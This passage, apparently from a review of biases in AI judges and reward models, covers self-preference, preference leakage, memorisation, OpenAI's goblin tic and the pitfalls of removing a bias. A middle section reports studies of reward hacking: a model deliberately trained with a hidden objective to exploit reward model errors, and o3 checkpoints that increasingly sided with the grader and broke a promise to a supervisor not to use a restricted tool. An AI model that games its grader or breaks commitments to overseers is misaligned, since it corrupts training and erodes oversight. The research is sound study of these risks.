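| GPT-4, summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline, and about half of the earlier results that were reproduced were no longer statistically significant. So most of what earlier studies had counted as self-preference was ordinary error on hard questions. Some effects were still large. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers on general knowledge a 62% chance, which implies about 43% for other models' wrong answers. Larger models tended to have more of the remaining self-preference, though the two results at the 70-billion-parameter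 scale each rest on fewer than 60 questions.

The baseline might also remove a real preference for the style of the judge's model family. If some of the other wrong answers came from models in that family, this preference would raise both probabilities and cancel out in the difference. Most of the judges in this study were models from 2024, so its percentages may not hold for the judges companies use in 2026.

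In the newest test, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues removed writing style as a factor by having judges score selections instead of generated text. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after the researchers controlled for quality and for how strict each judge was. But when selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

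Real quality and ordinary error explain much of judges' self-preference, but they don't explain the excess that Roytburg and colleagues found in some judges or the effect of authorship labels that Chae and colleagues found when quality was matched. Developers can easily remove the labels, but a preference for a familiar style is harder to remove because the style is part of the text.

### Preference leakage between related models

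A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often use a strong language model to write training examples for a smaller one, the student, and then to judge the student's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for a judge's bias towards students whose training data came from the judge itself or a related model.

In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, so that every student had one teacher. They then compared the students in pairs, with the teachers as judges. The leakage for one student is

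(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

and the score for a pair of students is the average of the two. If both teachers rate their own student at 60% and the other's at 40%, the score is 20%.

This design controls for answer quality by having both teachers judge the same answers, since a student that was simply better would do well with both. With Mistral 7B as the student, GPT-4o and Gemini had a leakage score of 23.6%, which would mean that each teacher gave its own student about 62% of the wins if the two students were evenly matched. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4%, but GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1%, so leakage doesn't occur between every pair of models. The score dropped as the relationship between judge and data generator became more distant.

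| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data generator had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The training method mattered as much as the relationship. The 23.6% score came from students that imitated their teacher's answers. The score fell to 5.2% when the teacher only labelled preference pairs and the student learned from them through DPO. Labelling pairs is closer to what an AI judge does for a reward model, so 23.6% probably overstates how much of a judge's preferences passes through preference labels alone.

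Leakage can occur even when the judge doesn't recognise its student. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their students' answers, they did roughly no better than guessing. But a small classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their origin. Rewriting the answers to remove those traces reduced the leakage. For GPT and Gemini, neutralising the style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the format cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes cut it less, from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

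The leakage score shows that two judges disagree in favour of their own students, but not which judge is right. To test that, the researchers used human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model that had learned from GPT-4's family, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's errors favoured the student. Its error rate was 17.8 points higher on pairs where humans had preferred the other response than on pairs where they had preferred the student's. Adjusting the scores on a separate set of examples reduced this difference to 7.3 points. The main experiments used models from 2024, and training data now mixes the output of many models, which could make leakage weaker between any one judge and student but harder to trace. In the experiments, leakage grew in proportion to the share of a teacher's text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it vanished.

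### Accidents of the dataset that reward models memorise

A reward model may also pick up patterns that no annotator or judge prefers, because they belong to the way somebody assembled the dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, published in July, looked for these patterns by asking how much a reward model's prediction for a pair depends on having seen that pair in training:

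memorisation = probability of the right prediction when the pair was in the training data − probability when it was not

If a reward model gives the winner a 90% chance after training on the pair but only 40% without it, the memorisation is 0.5. To estimate both probabilities, the researchers trained the same reward model, built on Llama 3.2 1B, on 25 subsets of the data, with each pair in 20 of them. They kept each user's pairs together so that a reward model couldn't learn someone's taste from one conversation and apply it to another in the test.

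They did this for two datasets of human choices. PRISM has 57,900 pairs, with responses from 21 language models. The part of Community Alignment they used has 137,000 pairs, all with responses from a single model. They then described each pair by features such as length, politeness, refusal and facts about the user, and trained a small network to predict memorisation from these features. The features accounted for 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment.

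In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the two responses. It contributed nearly twice as much as the next strongest, how strongly the user preferred the winner. The reward models had learned that text from certain models tends to win, although their inputs did not identify which model wrote each response. They did badly on unseen pairs in which a usually favoured model had lost. They did better on such pairs after training on them, which suggests that they had memorized the exceptions individually.

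Some of this preference is justified, since users also rated the favoured models' responses more highly. But knowing which model wrote an answer is a poor guide to whether it is good. A policy could earn a higher reward by imitating a favoured model's style without matching its content. The correlations with model style that Fein and colleagues found in larger reward models would fit this explanation, although they didn't test for memorisation.

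Every response in Community Alignment came from the same model, and the accidental pattern was among the users. The reward models poorly predicted the choices of users with at most a secondary education unless they had trained on data from those users. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' command of English or in the topics they discussed. They differed from other users in that nearly all had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. The reward models were never given anyone's education or recruitment wave, so they must have learned the pattern from the prompts and choices.

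The results also help explain why a few counterexamples do little to correct a preference for length. The reward models applied a general rule that longer and more compliant responses win, and memorised the pairs that broke it. In PRISM, the preferred response in the most heavily memorised pairs tended to be short, sometimes only one word. A reward model can correctly predict nearly every pair in its training data where the shorter response won and still favour the longer response in a new pair.

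The evidence is correlational, so another feature that accompanies model identity or recruitment could be responsible. The reward models were small, though a reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The researchers also deliberately trained for three passes through the data, even though accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one pass and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stopped earlier would probably see less memorisation.

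An ordinary test can easily miss such shortcuts. If the test pairs come from the same 21 models as the training pairs, learning which models usually win also raises a reward model's accuracy on the test. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on language models and groups of users that are not in the training data.

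## What optimisation does to a small preference, and what happens when one is removed

Many unwritten preferences look small in a comparison of two responses, but training and best-of-n selection can magnify them.

### A small weight under strong selection

Take an invented reward model whose score is

reward = quality + 0.3 × feature

Quality and the feature vary independently among a policy's responses, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the reward is 1² + 0.3² = 1.09. The feature contributes 0.09 of this, or about 8%, and its correlation with the reward is 0.3/√1.09, or 0.29. If a judge always prefers the response with the higher reward, the preferred response has more of the feature with a probability of

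1/2 + arcsin(0.29)/π ≈ 59%

This is about how often the longer response won in the Stack data.

If we sample 100 responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, its reward will be on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, assuming rewards are normally distributed. Multiplying this by the feature's correlation with the reward gives the average rise in the feature, 0.72 standard deviations. About 77% of the selected responses have more of the feature than the policy's average response.

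| Responses sampled | Average rise in quality | Average rise in the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.69 | 1.11 |

If the reward had measured only quality, selecting from 100 responses would have raised quality by 2.51 instead of 2.40. A test of quality could easily miss this 4% loss, but a regular user might notice the change in style.

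Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. The ideal policy multiplies starting probabilities by e^(r/β), so training in this example raises the average of each component by its weight divided by β. With β = 0.5, quality rises by 2 and the feature by 0.6. Halving β would double both increases.

Stronger optimisation leaves the ratio between the two rises at 0.3. The ratio changes if the responses hardly differ in quality, as they might when a good policy answers an easy question. If quality had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, it would account for only half of the variance in reward, and best-of-100 selection would raise the feature by 1.77 standard deviations.

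The feature also gains influence when the responses differ in quality but the reward model can't detect the difference. The WebGPT reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained was often wrong about which response people preferred, and nearly all of the reward gain from training with it came from making responses longer.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the most detailed public account of this process in a commercial model, explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

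OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

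The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found many of them in conversations where users had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The system prompt for this personality told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

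The prompt explains some of this, since a model told to be playful will use more whimsical metaphors. OpenAI looked for a further cause by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The preference was therefore widespread, but the percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

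OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions increased with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The rates themselves could still have been very different. For example, mentions might have tripled from 1% to 3% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

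Fine-tuning data could then reinforce the habit. Developers reuse responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the more often a model mentions goblins, the more goblins appear in the next round of training data. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

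A higher starting rate matters because the reward multiplies the existing odds. Suppose a goblin adds 0.3 points to the score and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a goblin by e³, or about 20. A model that starts with a goblin in one response out of 10,000 ends with one in 500. If fine-tuning first raises the starting rate to one in 1,000, the same reward raises it to about one in 50.

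OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, because by then the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had accompanied the reward.

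Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added a prompt instruction never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the rule appears twice in the published instructions. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. OpenAI also released a command that starts Codex without the rule.

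The Nerdy reward was meant to encourage playfulness, which the company had asked for in writing, but it also favoured a set of words that no document mentioned. The Codex instruction put the missing rule in writing, but it suppresses the words in the output without changing the trained model.

The comparison of outputs for the same task is good evidence that the reward favoured goblins. The evidence that the reward caused their spread is weaker, because OpenAI did not report retraining a model with only that reward removed. Its post also has no figures for a model trained entirely after the repairs.

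### Policies that learn what the grader rewards

A policy might also learn something more general than a particular habit, such as producing whatever it has learned will score highly with reward models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make. These fictional reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to Python code with variable names in camelCase, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers continued the pretraining of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs that presented the errors as fact. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first by fine-tuning it on examples and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward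 that contained the same 47. They removed any fine-tuning example in which one of the other five errors could have applied.

Reading the documents alone hardly changed the model's behaviour. But as it learned to exploit the 47 errors, it also began to exploit the five it had only read about. One of these was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. The model wrote such stanzas even though its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had never included one.

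A further test introduced new reward model errors through one of several news articles in the prompt. The article reported, for example, that reward models give higher scores to answers with unnecessary code blocks. When the researchers asked about a different article, the trained model sometimes put code blocks in its answer. To check that it wasn't just copying any preference it read about, they also tested it with articles about the preferences of mathematicians, academic reviewers and other groups. Before the model learned to exploit the errors, it followed reward models' preferences about as often as those of other groups, but the gap grew during that training.

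Marks and colleagues got similar results with two other sets of five held-out errors. Without training on the documents, the model exploited the held-out errors much less, so it needed to have read about reward models' preferences to generalise to the held-out ones. Ordinary pretraining data also include papers about these preferences, but those papers are far less uniform than the documents in the experiment. The study therefore shows that a policy can learn this behaviour, but it does not show that commercial training usually produces it.

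Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a similar tendency in models that nobody had trained to have it. The study, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, but in these experiments it was an automated system for scoring code.

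The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, such as double and single quotation marks. The other set reverses the preferences. The measure is

rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them and users don't − rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The two preferences had to conflict because, in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models assumed that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style after reading that EU law required it, reasoning that the leadership must endorse EU law.

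To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, increased during training. Results for pairs without the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. So the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever it read in the documents.

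Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not complete its task without the tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

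Documents saying that the grader rewards completion, instead of honesty, multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time, so it already behaved as though completing the task was what counted.

Training a model to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to the grader. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

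These results apply to coding tasks and checkpoints without safety training, and the researchers can't rule out that some difference between the documents favoured the grader. If the results also hold for preference-based rewards, correcting a reward model may have less effect than its developer expects. The researchers argue that training against a bad behaviour might only change what a model believes the grader rewards in certain situations. The model would then avoid the behaviour where it expects to be graded, which includes most tests, but might still show it elsewhere.

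### Taking a feature out of the reward

A developer who knows about an unwanted preference can change the data, for example by adding counterfactual examples, relabelling pairs or reweighting a rubric. Correcting the reward model's scores often takes less work. Most early work on such corrections concerned response length.

ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) built the correction into the reward model's structure. The network produces two scores from the same internal representation, one trained to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer discards the length score before training the policy. This removes the reward for padding, but it can also remove the reward for an explanation that needs more words, because a score uncorrelated with length can't favour longer answers even where they tend to be better.

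Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and calculates the score from it. To find the part that represents hedging, the researchers averaged the activations of answers that began with a hedge, subtracted the average for the same answers without it, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is a direction p. From each new activation h they then subtract the part that lies along p:

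corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

p · h measures how far the activation extends along the direction, and α sets the strength of the correction, with α = 1 removing everything along p. In most reward models the score is a weighted sum of the activation, w · h, so the correction changes it by −α × (p · h) × (w · p). If the hedging direction has no weight in the score, w · p is zero and the score stays the same.

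The correction worked well for hedges. Before it, the reward models had mostly preferred direct answers whether or not they could identify the right answer. Afterwards, every model preferred the direct answer when it could identify the right one and the hedged answer when it couldn't. The correction also narrowed the gap in accuracy between concise and verbose right answers, both for the older DeBERTa model, which had favoured long answers, and for the newer ones that had penalised them. In three of the five reward models, it made accuracy less dependent on the order of answer options.

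General accuracy barely fell. The average score on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction and 69.3% with the length, position and hedging corrections combined. The researchers had set 5 points as the largest acceptable loss.

The right strength differed between reward models. One test added a confidence level to each answer. The researchers removed the directions for "low", "medium" and "high" and measured how well the level the reward model favoured tracked its accuracy.

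| | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

The full correction doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B's preferences already tracked its accuracy fairly well, so removing them also removed useful information.

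The same problem makes sycophancy hard to remove. It is correct to agree with a user who says the capital of Australia is Canberra and wrong to agree with one who says it is Sydney, but both kinds of agreement may lie along the same direction. Fein and colleagues found that they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other side effects. They also class the preference for particular models' writing styles as resistant, because style is mixed up with content and its effect depends on the prompt.

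Best-of-n selection is a harder test than accuracy on fixed pairs because it picks the responses that the reward model scores most generously. The researchers had each corrected reward model choose among 64 responses to each prompt. On ordinary requests, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the quality of the chosen responses, adjusted for length, improved for four of the five reward models. On maths problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007 and the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. By this measure, there was little length preference for the correction to remove, so these gains don't show how well it would work on a stronger one.

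### Pressure on a correlated feature

Removing one preference can strengthen the effect of another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this bias substitution in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Three of them also worked on the correction just described.

They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted a length penalty from the score:

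reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ.

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

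Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and any change in sycophancy was not statistically significant. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

The researchers argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models already favour answers that sound confident. Replacing "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with "The answer is" saves roughly eight tokens, which is worth 0.64 points at λ = 8. Their argument explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy even without a preference for confidence.

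The effect depends on how features are correlated in the policy's own responses. Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 0.3 to length and 0.3 to confident tone, each measured in standard deviations, and that β is 0.5. For normally distributed features, training changes average confidence by

(weight on confidence + correlation × weight on length) / β

The change in length follows from the same formula with the two features swapped. The table shows what happens when a developer sets the weight on length to zero.

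| Correlation between length and confidence | Change in confidence before → after the correction | Change in length before → after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.3 → +0.6 | +0.3 → −0.3 |
| 0 | +0.6 → +0.6 | +0.6 → 0 |
| +0.5 | +0.9 → +0.6 | +0.9 → +0.3 |

If longer responses contain more hedges, length and confidence are negatively correlated, and the reward for length has been limiting the rise in confidence. Removing that reward doubles the rise, although the weight on confidence is unchanged. If longer responses sound more confident, removing it makes confidence rise less. In all three cases, a test on a fixed set of responses would give a weight of 0 on length and 0.3 on confidence.

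Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four starting policies for which a fixed test set gives identical results, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Training with the corrected reward then produces different outcomes for the four policies. They classify the possible outcomes by what happens to true quality and to the other unwanted features.

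| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful removal | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Length may be linked to sycophancy as well. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. After controlling for model and prompt, they found that responses endorsing the poster averaged 124.5 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length could therefore favour endorsement in conversations like these, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the trivia experiment. The researchers found no reliable link with length when they asked the models only for a verdict.

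Corrections can also fail because the test measures the wrong kind of correlation. A method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025 estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to ordinary requests, it cut the average strength of the overall correlation between reward and length in five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models now penalised length. In three of them, the within-prompt correlation was stronger than before the correction. In one case, the share of maths problems for which the reward model chose a correct answer fell by 3.6 percentage points.

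### When removal succeeds

By this definition, removal succeeds if the policy's true quality rises and no other unwanted feature changes. To check this, a developer has to train two policies from the same starting model, one with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, and compare their responses. Best-of-n selection can replace full training and takes less compute. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these comparisons are enough to distinguish success from substitution and overcorrection, provided the developer can measure true quality and knows which other features to watch. They recommend watching at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

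They also recommend repeating the test with starting models from different families, because the same correction can succeed with one model and fail with another. And they ask developers to report how much the correction changes the overall size of the scores. Suppose a correction simply halves every score in the first example of this section. This has the same effect as doubling β, so with β = 0.5 the rise in the unwanted feature falls from 0.6 to 0.3 standard deviations. The developer might conclude that the correction worked, but the rise in quality has also halved, from 2 to 1, and the feature's share of the reward is still 8%.

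None of the 30 published methods they reviewed had enough evidence to show that it succeeded. With five, true quality fell in at least one setting. These include the correction by Fein and colleagues, though it improved quality with four of the five reward models. Twelve others were reported to improve the policy, but without a check on whether the relevant features had changed, and the remaining 13 were not tested for their effect on the policy's true quality. Many of the methods may well have succeeded, but the published results are not enough to tell success from substitution.

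The evidence so far suggests that removing a preference is most likely to work when the feature has little to do with quality and the reward model represents it separately from anything useful. An answer's position in a list meets the first condition by definition. Hedging was easy to correct in tests where it was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Length is harder to correct because some questions need long answers, and agreement with the user is harder still. Even creature words have legitimate uses, as the frogs in OpenAI's data show, so a filter that deleted every example mentioning an animal would remove good examples along with the tics.

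Even a complete comparison covers only the features the developer chose to measure. A test of length, confidence and sycophancy would not have found the goblins, which OpenAI started counting only because a researcher had noticed a few.

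## How many comparisons the written principles decide

Researchers can count the preference pairs that the written principles leave undecided, rather than test for particular features. Something other than the principles determines the label in those pairs. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the term "discretion" for the latitude this gives a judge. They take the term from law, where judges also have to weigh principles that conflict or don't clearly apply.

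### Consensus, conflict and indifference

The method applies each principle to a preference pair separately. A principle favours whichever response follows it better, or neither if there is no clear difference. Every pair then falls into one of three cases:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each response.
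- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

The judge has discretion unless the principles are in consensus. Buyl and colleagues call a choice against a consensus arbitrary, and define a judge's arbitrariness as the share of consensus pairs in which the judge makes such a choice.

Suppose a specification has three principles, and a judge compares two answers, A and B, to each of four medical questions. In pair 1, A is accurate and tells a user with worrying symptoms to see a doctor, while B is inaccurate and doesn't recommend a doctor. In pair 2, A is accurate, while B contains an error but reads more smoothly. In pair 3, A explains the symptoms more accurately, but only B recommends seeing a doctor. In pair 4, both give the same advice, but B adds headings.

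| Pair | Be accurate | Refer to a doctor | Don't flatter | Case | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | neither | Consensus | A |
| 2 | A | neither | neither | Consensus | B |
| 3 | A | B | neither | Conflict | B |
| 4 | neither | neither | neither | Indifference | B |

The principles decide two of the four pairs, and the judge goes against them in one of those two, so arbitrariness is 50%. In pair 3 the principles conflict, and the judge chooses referral over accuracy. In pair 4 the principles give no reason to choose either response, and the judge may simply prefer headings.

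With many conflicts, one can estimate how highly a judge ranks each principle. Buyl and colleagues count how often the judge sides with each principle against each of the others. They then give every principle a weight, so that the sigmoid of the first principle's weight minus the second's matches how often the judge sides with the first over the second. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to principles instead of responses.

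The discrepancy between two judges is the share of principle pairs they rank in opposite orders. If one judge ranks referral first, accuracy second, and not flattering third, and another swaps the first two, they disagree on one of the three pairs, so the discrepancy is 33%. Identical rankings give 0%, reversed rankings 100%, and unrelated ones about 50%.

### What two public datasets leave open

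Buyl and colleagues applied these definitions to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Neither dataset comes with a complete list of the principles behind its labels, so they used 21 statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed about 1,000 American adults on what rules an AI should follow. The statements include "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech", each spelled out in a sentence. They used GPT-4o to determine which response each principle favoured.

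| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Human choices against a consensus | 28.9% | 14.4% |

The principles did not decide about 49% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 61% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. In most of these undecided pairs, none of the 21 principles favoured either response. Each principle on its own favoured neither response in more than half of the pairs.

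Annotators also often chose against a consensus. Taken together, the figures imply that the principles decided the comparison and matched the annotator's label for only about 36% of the HH-RLHF labels and 33% of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels. Annotators would produce an arbitrariness of 28.9% if they followed the consensus in 42% of the consensus pairs and tossed a coin in the others.

The annotators had never been told to apply the 21 statements, so "arbitrary" is a harsh word for their choices. Anthropic largely let the HH-RLHF crowd-workers rely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, according to its own account, which Buyl and colleagues quote. How often annotators went against a consensus also depended on what they were asked. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and safety separately, the helpfulness labels did so in 20.0% of cases and the safety labels in 14.0%.

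When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came last, which is unsurprising in data collected to reduce harm. No principle won or lost every conflict. The exact order is uncertain, since many pairs of principles conflicted fewer than 20 times.

### Do models share the annotators' priorities?

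Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on each dataset and also tested the most downloaded reward model for each. They asked language models directly which response in a pair was better, and allowed them to choose neither. Pairs for which a language model chose neither don't count towards its scores.

| Judge | Choices against a consensus, HH-RLHF / PKU-SafeRLHF | Discrepancy with human priorities, HH-RLHF / PKU-SafeRLHF |
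|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Llama 3 8B | 21.8% / 13.6% | 14.3% / 15.9% |
| Reward model built on Mistral 7B | 22.9% / 13.1% | 20.5% / 16.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model | 21.0% / 18.3% | 28.4% / 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% / 0.9% | 35.1% / 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% / 6.9% | 36.6% / 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% / 7.7% | 52.8% / 16.1% |

The reward models trained on a single dataset came closest to its annotators' priorities. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 14.3% means that the Llama reward model ranked about 30 pairs in the opposite order to people. On the same data, GPT-4o ranked about 74 pairs in the opposite order.

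These reward models also reproduced many of the annotators' departures from the principles. If the departures in HH-RLHF were random, training on tens of thousands of pairs should have averaged most of them out. The Llama reward model still went against the consensus 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the annotators. This suggests that some departures follow a pattern a model can learn, although a similar figure could also result if the reward model was inaccurate or GPT-4o misread the principles.

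The language models followed the consensus more closely than people did but often resolved conflicts differently. GPT-4o's near-perfect score means little, because GPT-4o also decided what the consensus was. The three language models generally shared priorities and tended to rank democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top.

Training Llama 3 8B by reinforcement learning with the reward models did not bring its stated choices closer to people's. On HH-RLHF its discrepancy was 69.0% before training and 71.2% after, well within the margin of error. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that RLHF may not pass human priorities on to a policy. But the trained model went against the consensus in 67% of HH-RLHF pairs, which is worse than chance, so it may have been bad at comparing two responses in a prompt. The responses it wrote itself could still have reflected what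 it learned from the reward model.

### Conflicts within OpenAI's Model Spec

The two datasets are old and the 21 statements are short. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in a much more detailed document, OpenAI's Model Spec. They drew random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. After removing near-duplicates, they had more than 300,000 scenarios.

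Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to scenarios that each involved two values. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), which the researchers used to score every response. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value divided the models more. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

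Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Spec. They gave the whole document to three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which flagged responses that broke it or whose compliance was unclear, and took the majority verdict.

| | Random scenarios | Scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| No model flagged | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one model flagged | 23.9% | 82.1% |
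| All five models flagged | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The headline result, that violations are 5 to 13 times as frequent where models disagree, counts only scenarios where all five models were flagged. The 5 comes from a rise in the share of such scenarios from 1.1% to 5.1%. The 13 comes from sorting scenarios by disagreement, where the share rose from 0.7% among those with the least disagreement to 9.7% among those with the most.

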